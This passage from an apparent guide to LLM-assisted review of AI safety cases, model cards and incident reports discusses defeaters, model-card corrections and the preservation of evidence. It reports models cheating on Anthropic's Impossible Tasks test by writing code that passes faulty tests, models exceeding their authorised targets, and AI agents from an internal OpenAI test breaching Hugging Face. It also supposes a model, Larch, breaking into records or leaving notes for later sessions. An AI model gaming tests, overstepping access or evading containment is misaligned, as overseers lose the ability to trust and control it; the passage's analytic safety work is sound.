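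They also compared cases generated by GPT-4o with human-written ones. In one dataset, the generated cases contained counterparts to 99% of the human-written elements, but the links between them matched poorly, scoring 0.18 out of 1. In a second dataset, the figures were 75% and 0.50. The researchers used only seven human-written cases as the reference and had GPT-4o add the links separately. The exact scores therefore matter less than the pattern that a generated case can contain the right claims and evidence but connect them wrongly.

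### Generating candidate defeaters

Once the structure is sound, the tool can look for defeaters. Its instructions should require it to state what the problem is, which element it affects and why it matters there. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, contrasts two defeaters for adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The first is that there might be "an unconsidered factor somewhere", which nobody could investigate. The second is that the case does not cover incorrect sensor inputs, and it identifies the claim about test objectives that this undermines.

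The early experiments compared the model's defeaters with a list that people had already written. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) describes one in which researchers gave an LLM 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters. This design credits a model for repeating what people already know but not for finding a good defeater that they missed.

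In the first of two studies, Viger and his colleagues had GPT-4 generate 171 defeaters for parts of two industrial cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the collider from its own beam. Three reviewers assessed them. About 52% gave concrete information on all three points (what, where and why), and only about 5% contained hallucinations so bad that editing could not make the defeater usable. One of the better defeaters was that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single system to detect beam loss.

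In the second study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on assurance cases. They added about 32% of the defeaters it suggested to their cases. About 30% of the defeaters in this study came only from the model and about 23% only from people, so relying on either alone would have missed a substantial share. The participants found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

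These results are encouraging, but eight people is a small group, and adoption is an indirect measure of value. An engineer may add a defeater because it reveals a serious gap or just because it is easy to answer. The study also can't show how many defeaters both the people and the model missed. Several of Viger's collaborators work at Critical Systems Labs, which has since built defeater generation into a commercial product.

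Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, tried to estimate how many were missing. As he reports in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025), he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the claims in an engineering report and compared the two lists. He then borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and see how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two lists and *m* is the number of defeaters on both, the estimated total is

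> *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

A large overlap suggests that few defeaters remain. For a list of 40 defeaters, Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70, though he calls the figures speculative. The method assumes that the two sets of defeaters were found independently, which is doubtful for models with similar training data. If both models tend to miss the same defeaters, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

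Bloomfield also noticed that neither model found the defeater he considered most important, although both found the general class it belonged to. Such an omission is easy to miss in a long list. He also warns of "swamping", where there are so many plausible doubts that engineers lose sight of the few that matter.

### Deciding which defeaters are good

One obvious remedy for swamping is to filter the list by quality, but experts may not agree on which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed ratings of the GPT-4 defeaters from Viger's first study. Two raters had scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater as absent, generic or specific. (Rohlinger and colleagues count 172 defeaters in the dataset, one more than Viger.)

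They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of defeaters on which the raters agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

> *κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Case | What is wrong | Where | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
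| Large Hadron Collider | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The raters agreed most on where a defeater applied and less on why it mattered. For cruise control, they gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave the top score most of the time, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when most scores are the same, but disagreeing on 33 of 75 defeaters is still a lot.

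Rohlinger and colleagues propose software that rates defeaters automatically, and report an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.84 out of 1. Where two raters disagreed, they appear to have counted the software as right if it matched either one. When checked against each rater separately, the same version scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It gave the top "why" score to 40 of the 42 disputed cruise control defeaters and 46 of the 50 disputed collider ones, so it would filter out very few.

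A tool can reasonably merge duplicate defeaters and list first those that affect the main claim. It shouldn't discard a defeater because a model rates the reasoning as weak, since one expert might dismiss a defeater that another would pursue.

### Answering a defeater

The tool should normally put a defeater to the author as a query. It may be unable to look up whether the copy of the records system was offline on 2 June, and someone at the developer has to judge whether ten minutes is long enough and defend that judgement. The author can respond to either query with evidence that removes the doubt or with a narrower claim that the existing evidence supports. If neither is possible, the defeater stays in the case as a residual risk.

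| Query to the author | An answer that deals with the doubt | A rewording that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Larch open a patient's record in May? If so, how? | Withdraw G1, remove the password and argue from access controls instead | "Larch cannot break into the records by technical means" |
| During which attempts was the copy online? | Repeat the 8 invalid attempts | "Larch did not gain access in any of the 20 attempts" |
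| Why are ten-minute attempts enough? | Test for a full day, or end each session after ten minutes and wipe its files | "Testing found no evidence that Larch can break in" |

The sentences in the last column may all be true, so a tool that edits text could easily produce them. "Testing found no evidence that Larch can break in" fits the log better than "Larch cannot break in", and a reviewer checking the sentence against the log would approve it. But the hospital wants to know whether its records are safe, and the new sentence doesn't establish that. The claim above it, that the hospital can safely connect Larch to a pharmacy computer, still depends on Larch being unable to break in.

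Limiting each session to ten minutes also narrows the claim, but it requires a change in the pharmacy. Somebody has to build the limit, test it and make sure that Larch can't leave itself notes for the next session. A tool can propose the limit but can't assume that it's already in place.

The same applies to evidence. When DeepSeek-R1 found that the pump's overinfusion goal had no support, it suggested adding infusion pump test results, hazard analyses or clinical data, which is sensible advice to an author. If the tool had added a circle labelled "infusion pump test results" to the diagram, the diagram would have looked complete but cited tests that perhaps nobody had run.

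An LLM may lose part of a claim's meaning even when the task is to preserve it. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro turn 285 claims from real safety cases into short logical statements and then back into English. The meaning changed or disappeared in 36 of them, about 13%. One claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations", and a qualifier like this can determine what a safety case commits to. Bloomfield found the translation back into English useful for spotting such losses, but it can hide a mistake in the first translation. If the model had turned "somebody has performed this assessment" into "this assessment is adequate", the English version would repeat the error. An LLM might lose less when it simply rewords a sentence, because logical statements are more restrictive than ordinary prose.

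The author's answer should be recorded with the defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026), by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, proposes a standard form for this, based on a review of 46 papers. The form records who or what raised the defeater, which version of the case it concerned, why it matters, how the team dealt with it and what risk remains. It also keeps rejected defeaters, with the discussion that led to the rejection. This saves the next reviewer from raising the same doubt, and lets them reopen it if the reason for rejecting it no longer applies. The researchers have tried the form on two systems but have not yet tested it with users.

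### Revising and reviewing again

Answering one defeater can create others. If the developer limits Larch's sessions to ten minutes, the next review should check whether Larch could start a second session by itself. If the team removes the password from the shared folder, someone should ask where else staff keep passwords.

The revision may also affect distant parts of the case. Viger proposes describing the change to an LLM and asking it which elements need to be reviewed again. In early tests, this worked well for tightly constrained changes, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another. His team was still testing broader changes, where the main risk is that the model misses an important element. The author should therefore follow the arrows up from each changed element to the main claim, regardless of which elements the tool lists.

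This process has no natural end, because an LLM can always produce another doubt. The accountable owner has to decide when the remaining defeaters are acceptable, and an empty list from the tool is a poor reason to stop.

### The NASA objection

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA, doubt that LLMs should be used for this work at all. They reviewed 14 proposals for using LLMs to write assurance arguments, find defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. They concluded that none had shown the idea to be effective.

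Graydon and Lehman start from the ordinary engineering rule that anyone who wants to use a tool in safety work must show that it is fit for the purpose. Only eight of the works described a study of the method's effectiveness, and in their view those studies tested the wrong things. Some asked the model about notation, such as whether one element can have several children. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them doesn't make anyone good at safety arguments.

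Other studies checked whether the model could reproduce what people had written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen the answers. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real aircraft certification requires. A close match also means little unless somebody has shown that the human version was good.

Their next premise is that an LLM reproduces patterns from its training data whether or not the result is true. Graydon and Lehman give the example of a Google search for safety cases for "PES", an abbreviation engineers use for programmable electronic systems. Google's AI summary treated it as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves among reasonable remarks about claims and evidence.

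Plausible text is especially dangerous in an argument because readers judge an argument partly by whether it makes sense. In Viger's example, an engineer asks an LLM whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model answers that it is, because infrared sensors let the brakes work in the dark. The reason would be good, but the car has no infrared sensors. Unlike faulty software, which may crash when someone runs it, a faulty safety argument goes undetected until a person notices the fault or the system fails.

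People therefore have to supervise the model. Supervising is a different task from writing, and Graydon and Lehman point out that nobody knows how well engineers do it. Engineers may stop thinking the problem through for themselves, or accept the model's work to save time. The important measure is how safe the result is when people and the tool work together, and the studies Graydon and Lehman reviewed didn't include it.

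They also don't expect automation to save much beyond typing, because most of the effort in a safety argument is thinking, which the model can't do for the engineer. If LLMs are useful because they have learned common patterns of defeaters, a checklist of those patterns might work just as well. Some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are ordinary hazards that a team's safety analysis should already have found.

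### Replies to the objection

Viger replies that the danger depends on how the engineer uses the output. If the tool only asks questions, a hallucination creates false doubt instead of false confidence, which leads to excessive caution. The hallucinated infrared sensors could lead to a disaster if they appeared in the argument as a reason to trust the brakes. But if the tool asked "What happens when the infrared sensors get dirty?", the engineer would reply that there aren't any and move on.

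This is a good but incomplete reply, and another reason to prefer queries. But a tool that only generates questions can still cause false confidence if the team takes a short list as a sign that the case is strong. Checking false doubts also leaves less time for real ones. The practitioners in Viger's study left out about two defeaters for every one they adopted.

His user study partly meets the demand for evidence, since it observed engineers at work and counted what they found without the model. It didn't measure whether the finished cases were better, and no experiment described here compared an LLM with an engineer using a checklist. Gohar and colleagues intend their taxonomy to serve as a checklist, so it could be used for that comparison. Until someone does this, Graydon and Lehman are right to call these tools experimental. Their objection is much stronger against letting an LLM write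 the argument than against letting it raise doubts that an engineer then investigates.

Bloomfield thinks engineers should for now have to justify using AI on a safety case, but in future they may have to justify not using it. If a tool regularly found serious defeaters that people missed, a company that had declined to run it would have to explain that decision after an accident. Current evidence is far from showing that any tool does this, but models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 wrote the defeaters in Viger's first study.

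Bloomfield, however, gives one of the best reasons for caution. He distinguishes people who produce a good safety case despite struggling with it from those who produce one because they struggled. Some of the difficulty comes from managing long documents, and everyone would be glad to lose it. The rest comes from trying to understand the system, and the British nuclear regulator's principles treat a safety case as a way of demonstrating that understanding. An engineer who spends a week failing to explain why Larch can't reach the patient records may realise that it can, but she may never find out if an LLM writes a convincing explanation in ten seconds.

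Bloomfield found that discussing defeaters with a model supported his understanding, but was also "somewhat addictive" and could displace actual thinking. A sensible compromise is for engineers to write their own defeaters before running the tool, which also fits what Viger's practitioners said about using it after a first pass.

### How far this applies to frontier AI

These experiments covered cars, a drug pump, a messaging server and a particle accelerator, and Gohar and colleagues' own examples come largely from drones. None of the experiments used a safety case for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The structural findings probably apply to safety cases for these models too, since a duplicated label or an unsupported goal looks the same whatever the system is. The adoption and hallucination rates may differ, because LLMs were trained on far more text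 about how sensors and batteries fail than about how safety cases for AI fail.

The biggest difference is in how well engineers can answer a defeater. If someone doubts a drone's battery monitor because it may be uncalibrated, the team can calibrate it and check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that traditional assurance depends on a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which engineers consider infeasible for AI. If someone suspects that Larch could break in when given a prompt that nobody has tried, the team can reduce the doubt by testing more prompts, but can't remove it because there will always be others they haven't tried.

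Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro also rests on a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A review tool could usefully check whether the tests would have revealed that ability, but with only the published document, it would lack the records that the outside reviewers also lacked. The developer should run the tool before publication, when the people who designed the tests can still answer questions.

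If a team can't settle a doubt about the model, it may be able to rely on a safeguard outside the model. Bloomfield argues that guards, such as protective limits around a system, let engineers show that the system is safe with only limited knowledge of its components. The hospital could keep the patient records on a network that the pharmacy computer can't reach. The safety case would then depend on the network's design, which engineers can inspect, and much less on what Larch failed to do in ten minutes on 2 June.

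## Checking the numbers and claims of a model card

A model card contains less argument than a safety case but many more figures. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is over 300 pages long, and a company choosing a model may read only the lines about the tests it cares about. In most of the published corrections described below, the developer had attached the wrong name, setting or description to a real result or quotation. A reviewer usually has to trace a claim back to the run or document it came from to find such a mistake.

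### Linking each claim to a record

The tool first lists every checkable claim. One sentence may contain several. For example, "Larch refused 94% of harmful requests, more than the previous version" gives a percentage and a comparison, and implies that the team tested the version it is releasing. The tool then looks for the record that would confirm or refute each claim.

| Claim in Larch's card | Record that would settle it | What the tool might find |
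|---|---|---|
| Larch refused 94% of harmful requests | Log of 3 March | 455 refusals, with 16 of the 500 requests missing |
| The tested version is the released one | Version numbers in the log and the release notes | The log has version 1.2, the release is 1.3 |
| It refused more than the previous version | Both logs, with their settings | A different program graded the older run |
| Nobody has tested it in any language but English | The folder of all test runs | A Spanish run from 20 February |

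If the tool can't find a record for a claim, it should ask the author for the source, since an engineer may have the record on her own computer.

The link needs to include the settings of the run as well as the file name. For DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic had to replace the model that graded the answers because the original was no longer available. Anthropic warns in its card that the choice of grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points. Effort, meaning how long a model reasons before it answers, also matters. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs safety tests at the lowest effort it deploys and capability tests at the highest. Two scores from the same document may therefore reflect quite different amounts of reasoning.

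These details also explain many differences between one card and the next. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 card that figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. When Anthropic fixed a bug in a test of computer use and let the model write more per turn, it found that it had been underreporting Claude Mythos Preview's score. A tool that compares cards should put the settings beside each figure and ask the author about a difference only if the settings don't explain it.

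Two cards can also use the same term with different meanings. Anthropic rewrote its definition of "CB-2", the threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, between the cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. It regards the change as a clarification and thinks its earlier conclusions still hold, but the tool should still link each claim that a model "does not cross CB-2" to the definition in force at the time.

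### Recomputing the figures

An LLM can identify which numbers belong together, and an ordinary program can then do the arithmetic. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives Opus 4's rate of harmless responses as 97.92% in one thinking mode, 98.94% in the other and 98.43% overall. The overall figure is exactly the average of the two, as it should be if the team ran the same number of prompts in each mode.

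A figure in a model card can look impossible because a detail is missing. Surge AI ran Fable 5 on GDP.pdf, a test with 100 prompts about business documents, in which an answer passes only if it meets every condition. One attempt at each prompt would give a whole-number percentage, but Anthropic reports Surge's result as 29.8%. The card mentions averaging over "completed runs", so Surge probably ran the prompts several times. The number of runs that failed to complete matters more, because leaving them out makes the model look better than it is if it tends to stall on the longest documents.

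A tool can also report a contradiction where there is none. In the same card, Mythos 5 scores 0.384 on the BenchCAD test in one paragraph and 0.379 two paragraphs later, but the first figure covers 17,874 files and the second covers a random sample of 1,000.

### Comparing the wording with the evidence

The mismatch between "low" and "very low" in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card was easy to see from the text. It is harder to tell whether a word such as "similar" or "reliable" fits the numbers.

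In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic describes that model's harmless response rate with extra safeguards as "well within the margin of error" of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rates are 98.76% ± 0.27 and 98.96% ± 0.22. The difference is 0.20 points, barely less than Sonnet 3.7's margin of 0.22, so a tool might object to "well within". But both rates are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the margin for the difference is

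> √(0.27² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.35

A difference of 0.20 is well within that, so the wording is defensible. The tool would have made the card worse by changing it to "just within".

A score of zero also needs careful wording. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so in 0% of cases. A tool could ask whether Astra also ran without those safeguards, since the sentence is ambiguous. It could also ask for the number of runs, because after *n* independent runs with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), or 3% after 100 runs.

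Even a very large number of runs wouldn't show how the model behaves in situations unlike the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the alignment tests to make this point. The change log now includes the statement that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A review tool could have raised the same doubt before publication, but OpenAI had to decide how much confidence its tests justified.

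The meaning of a score can also depend on how the developer counts refusals. In some tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success to get a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 10, for a score of 60. Its successor also answers 50 correctly but refuses 30, so it scores 80 without showing any more knowledge. The outside review *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that the few large jumps in Astra's scores are probably artefacts of this method. The tool should flag a claim like "the model improved by 20 points" if it can't find how many of those points came from refusals.

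### Looking for what is missing

A tool can't discover an omitted test by reading the card alone. It needs the test plan or the folder of runs, where it might find the Spanish run that contradicts Larch's card. It should then ask why the result is missing, because there may be a good reason, such as the engineer having stopped the run after three prompts.

A review tool can also check a new card against earlier ones for omissions. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 card to clarify that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If an earlier card included such a statement, a tool could have noticed that the original Opus 4.5 card lacked it. Only Anthropic knew whether it had changed the practice or just left out the paragraph.

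Some of a model card's information may be in another document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the newer model's known limitations, safety policies and evaluation approach. This avoids copying errors, but a reviewer must open the older card and check whether each limitation still applies.

### Checking again after late edits

The Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card includes a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Each task asks a model to write code, but a hidden fault, such as a bug in the tests, makes the task essentially unsolvable. The honest response is to report the problem. A model can instead cheat by writing code that returns whatever answer passes the tests. Anthropic measured how often each model cheated, with and without an instruction not to.

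On 2 September 2025, Anthropic corrected the results:

| Model | Cheating without the instruction | With it, as first published | With it, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 10% | 7% |

The first column also contains updated figures, which changed slightly because Anthropic had enlarged the sample.

The corrected results reverse the ranking of the two models, but the caption below the table in the corrected card still has the old conclusion. It describes Opus 4 as the better model when given the instruction and suggests that it may be more "steerable" than Sonnet 4. It also states that the instruction cut cheating by a factor of over 9 for Opus 4 and 4.5 for Sonnet 4. The corrected figures give factors of about 2.7 (51/19) for Opus 4 and about 7.3 (51/7) for Sonnet 4.

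The error may have spread further. The chapter's introduction gives an average fall in cheating, compared with Sonnet 3.7, of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, but doesn't explain the calculation. Adding up each model's rates across the six columns of the full table gives 109 for Opus 4, 89 for Sonnet 4 and 283 for Sonnet 3.7. The fall for Sonnet 4 is 1 − 89/283, or 69%, which matches the card. For Opus 4 it is 1 − 109/283, or 61%. The 67% may come from the uncorrected figures, but the result also depends on the method, since averaging the percentage fall in each column gives 59% for Opus 4 and 65% for Sonnet 4. The tool should show Anthropic this arithmetic and ask how the company calculated the average.

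The footnote announcing the correction also needs a query. It mentions an error in the original number for Opus 4 but gives new figures for both models, so a reader can't tell whether Sonnet 4's figure changed because of the same error or the larger sample.

Sometimes an author has to edit a model card because the product has changed. In June 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. It rewrote the card's main description of the safeguards, removed a footnote and deleted the word "further" from another passage. But it kept the description of the original safeguards in the section on the model's welfare, because the concerns recorded there were about those safeguards. A tool that updated every mention would have made the model appear to object to the new safeguards, which it had never been asked about.

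### What a tool could have found

Anthropic's changelogs list several other errors that a review tool might have caught before publication. The first two rows of the table show corrections to the card for Mythos Preview, the next three to the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the last to the card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

| Error | What a tool could see | What it would need from a person | Best action |
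|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation credited to Mythos Preview came from Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's name in the original transcript | Whether the passage still belongs in the card | Flag, with the transcript |
| Findings by Eleos AI Research came from an old version of its report | Differences from the newer version, if the tool had it | Which version was final | Query to Eleos |
| Three sections had figures labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable" | A mismatch with the text or run log | Which model ran, if the log is unclear | Flag, or query without a log |
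| Fable 5 did best on a business simulation at "high effort", but the card had "max effort" | The scores at each effort level | Whether those are the published runs | Flag, with the scores |
| The BenchCAD text described a grading change that the published runs didn't use | The version of the code that graded the runs | When the team adopted the change | Query to the engineer |
| The Impossible Tasks figures were wrong | A mismatch with the results file | What caused the error | Flag, with the correct figures |

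Attributing the quotation to Opus 4.6 would have made the sentence true, but the sentence was in a list of Mythos Preview's behaviour. Anthropic removed the quotation instead.

If Anthropic had given a review tool the outdated report from Eleos, which studies whether AI systems might have welfare, the tool could have confirmed findings that Eleos had since changed. Before publication, somebody should ask each outside contributor whether the version cited is still current.

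A similar problem could affect the BenchCAD description. If the tool had compared the description with the latest grading code, it might have found the change there and approved the false sentence. The tool needed the grading code from when the team ran the test.

The effort setting illustrates why a tool shouldn't choose the more likely wording. If one passage had "high" and another had "max", an LLM might well have picked "max" because more effort usually gives better results, but the correct setting was "high".

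Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block some requests and pass them to a weaker model. The wrong names on figures therefore matter to a customer who can buy only Fable 5 and needs to know whether a chart includes the effect of those safeguards.

A reviewer could have found the Impossible Tasks error from public documents. Anthropic published the correct numbers in an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, four weeks before it corrected the original card. A tool that compared the two documents could at least have flagged the mismatch.

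### The wrong section number

Anthropic's changelog places the BenchCAD correction in Section 8.15.4, but the table of contents lists BenchCAD in Section 8.16.4.

This isn't necessarily an error, because a card can discuss a test in more than one place. But Section 8.15.4, "Evaluation Methodology", doesn't mention BenchCAD. It covers tests in which several copies of a model work together, and explains how Anthropic counted tokens and time. Section 8.16.4 matches the changelog: it describes BenchCAD, including the grading change, and says that the published scores don't use that change.

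The changelog therefore almost certainly has the wrong section number. Someone may have typed a 5 instead of a 6, or used the numbering from an older draft. The second explanation seems less likely, because an entry from two weeks earlier correctly places another test in Section 8.17.6. Anthropic may also have changed something in 8.15.4 and combined the two corrections, though there is no sign of this.

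A wrong cross-reference is normally something a tool can fix by itself. This one is in a changelog, which is a record of what somebody did on 25 June, and the current card can't show what either section contained on 24 June. If the tool has the earlier copy, it can compare the two and settle the matter. Otherwise it should ask:

> The 25 June entry places the BenchCAD correction in Section 8.15.4, which covers multi-agent tests, but BenchCAD is in Section 8.16.4. Which section did you change, and did you change anything in the other?

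The corrected section also has a new typo, "future system cardsWe proposed", probably where somebody inserted a sentence. The tool can add the missing full stop and space. It should not change the nearby claim that Anthropic expects the grading change to have a "negligible" effect. The old grading rejected some correct shapes, and Anthropic noticed this with models like GPT-5.5, so the change could affect a rival's score more than Anthropic's own. The tool could ask how many answers the old grading rejected for each model.

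### How often models notice such errors

The August 2026 audit by Alharbi gives the most detailed results on which planted errors an LLM finds. The 145 errors included contradictory numbers, conclusions that went beyond or contradicted the results, and descriptions that didn't match their figures. A model got credit only if it identified where the error was and what was wrong.

The overall rates given earlier, 12.1% normally and 22.2% with an instruction to cross-check, hide large differences between kinds of error. These are the shares each of the two models found with the ordinary prompt when it had only the text:

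| Planted error | Example | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | "Significantly outperforms", with a p-value of 0.08 | 28% | 67% |
| Contradictory number | A speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract, 2.25 in the results | 1% | 36% |
| Reversed trend | "Accuracy degrades with depth", when the tables show it improving | 0% | 0% |

Part of the difference is probably that a model may be able to spot an invalid statistical claim within a single sentence, but has to compare two passages to find a contradictory number. This is worrying for model cards, where a typical mistake is a summary that doesn't match a table 200 pages away.

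With text alone, the instruction to cross-check raised Qwen's detection rate from 11% to 22% and Pixtral's from 18% to 25%. Nine of the planted errors could be found only by looking at an image, and even when given the figures, neither model reliably checked any of them against the image. Developers therefore can't rely on models like these to notice that a chart is labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

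The exact rates warrant caution. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and they were asked to write a peer review, not only to look for errors. Pixtral also proposed the planted errors and judged whether the reviews had found them. Alharbi rechecked a sample of 63 judgements and agreed with 92.1%. The experiment measured recall but not precision, so we don't know how many false findings an author would have to read to get these results. Newer tools may do much better, as the GPT-5 checker described earlier did on a different set of papers.

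The findings about papers should apply best to the parts of a card that resemble a paper, such as summaries, tables, charts and comparisons with other models. But the papers in Alharbi's main sample had at most 40 pages, and many system cards are several times longer.

Alharbi also made sure that a reader could detect every planted error from the paper itself. A reader of the Mythos Preview card, however, might not have been able to tell that a quotation came from another model. A tool given only the card might therefore find a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones. It might do better with the run logs and transcripts, but none of these experiments tested that.

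### When software drafts the card

A developer can avoid many copying mistakes by having a program fill in the card's tables from the results files. An LLM can then draft the text around them. Drafting tools still make mistakes, so it makes sense to have a second LLM check the draft against the same files.

Checking a card against its source files catches mistakes in drafting but not mistakes in the files. Suppose the program that summarised Larch's refusal test counted the 16 server faults as harmful answers and saved the result as 91%. The drafting tool writes 91% in the card, the checking tool finds 91% in the file, and the card passes. Using tools from different companies would not catch the error, because their agreement shows only that both read the file correctly.

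Suppose 5 of every 100 figures are wrong because of drafting mistakes and another 2 because of mistakes in the files. A checker that catches 90% of the drafting mistakes leaves 0.5 of them, plus both mistakes from the files. The total falls from 7 to 2.5, but 80% of the remaining errors are of a kind the checker can't find, even if it is run again.

To find errors in a figure, somebody has to obtain it in another way. A separate program could count the refusals in the raw log, or an engineer could rerun part of the test. Anthropic did something similar with GDP.pdf by running the test itself as well as publishing Surge's results. It couldn't reproduce Surge's numbers, and its own were lower. The difference gives readers a reason for caution that Surge's results alone wouldn't have, though it doesn't show who was right.

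Even an official source can be wrong. BenchCAD's published instructions to the model had a typo that swapped all four camera positions, which Anthropic corrected before running the test. A tool that compared the two versions would have found a real difference, but changing Anthropic's copy to match the published one would have restored the error.

### Correcting a card after publication

When a developer corrects a published card, it should add a dated entry with the old and new wording, the reason for the change and its effect on the card's conclusions. It should also keep every earlier version available. For Larch, a good entry might be:

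> On 20 May, we changed "refused 94% of harmful requests" in Section 3 to "refused 94% of the 484 harmful requests that reached the model", because a server fault stopped 16 of the 500 requests. The refusal rate and our conclusions are unchanged. The 2 May version remains available here.

A hospital that used the card can see from this entry whether it needs to do anything.

Anthropic puts a dated changelog at the front of its system cards, but the entries vary in quality. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the section describing its multi-agent tests. The entry gives the old and new wording, but not the reason for the change or whether it affects any comparison between scores. Another entry, in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, records only that Anthropic corrected "a minor error" in the description of a figure. Without the old wording,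 a reader can't check whether the error was minor.

A much more informative entry in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card concerns ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles for testing AI. The card had wrongly stated that the company trained the model only on the public training puzzles, when it had also used material from the public test set. A chart also mistakenly showed scores on the public test set, so some of the puzzles behind those scores may have been in the model's training data. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set, which it hadn't trained on.

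Even this entry is partly unclear. It includes a note that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set, which was not true of the original chart. The note presumably refers to the corrected card, and a few extra words would have made that clear.

OpenAI also puts a dated change log at the top of the Astra card. In the entry on alignment, OpenAI explains what the new text adds, including which tests it built after training and how one of them relates to an earlier incident at Hugging Face. The entry doesn't quote the old and new wording, so a reader needs the earlier copy to see exactly what changed. For later versions of a model, OpenAI often publishes a separate document, such as the addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra listed on its *Deployment safety* page. This leaves the original text intact, but a reader who finds only the original may not realise that there is more.

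Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) carries a notice that cards "may be updated from time to time" but gives its publication date only as May 2026. If a customer saved one copy on 10 May and another on 25 May, that date wouldn't show which was newer. In a footnote to the older *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, Google DeepMind warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards, which helps readers avoid mistaking the effect of a new test method for an improvement in the model.

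A program can reliably compare the old and new versions of a model card and list every changed passage with its section number, which would have prevented the confusion over BenchCAD. The list would also reveal any change the author had forgotten or hadn't meant to make. The author then has to give the reason for each change and decide whether any of the card's conclusions should change too.

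## Checking incident reports without altering the evidence

A team can't rerun an incident, and the notes that one or two witnesses made that day may be the only record of it. If a review tool tidies those notes, it can destroy that evidence.

Drafts matter too, because a regulator or court may later ask what a company knew and when. In July 2026, AI agents (language models that can act by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

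Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) stated that the company did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested either a hosted model tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither guess was right, as OpenAI announced five days later that the agents behind the attack were its own and had come from an internal test.

A tool could add OpenAI's name to the 16 July post, which would make it more accurate but would also make Hugging Face seem to have known the answer from the start. Anyone judging the company's decisions in those five days would then judge them unfairly. The wrong guesses also show which explanations the company was considering.

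### Four layers

An incident report is built from four kinds of material, and a tool should have more freedom with some than with others.

| Layer | In Larch's report | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs and statements | The server log for 9 May and the pharmacist's note | Search and quote them, but never rewrite them |
| Timeline | "14:10: Larch gives a dose ten times too high" | Flag clashes of time, identity or count, with both sources |
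| Causal analysis | "The model misread a decimal point" | Ask what else could explain the event |
| Lessons | "We added a range check on 12 May" | Suggest wording for the author to accept or reject |

Suppose the pharmacist wrote "abt 2, Larch said 50 shd be 5". The tool shouldn't spell out the abbreviations or replace "abt 2" with "14:10", because the vague time suggests that she was relying on memory rather than a clock. If investigators need a typed or translated version, the tool can save one in a separate file labeled as a copy.

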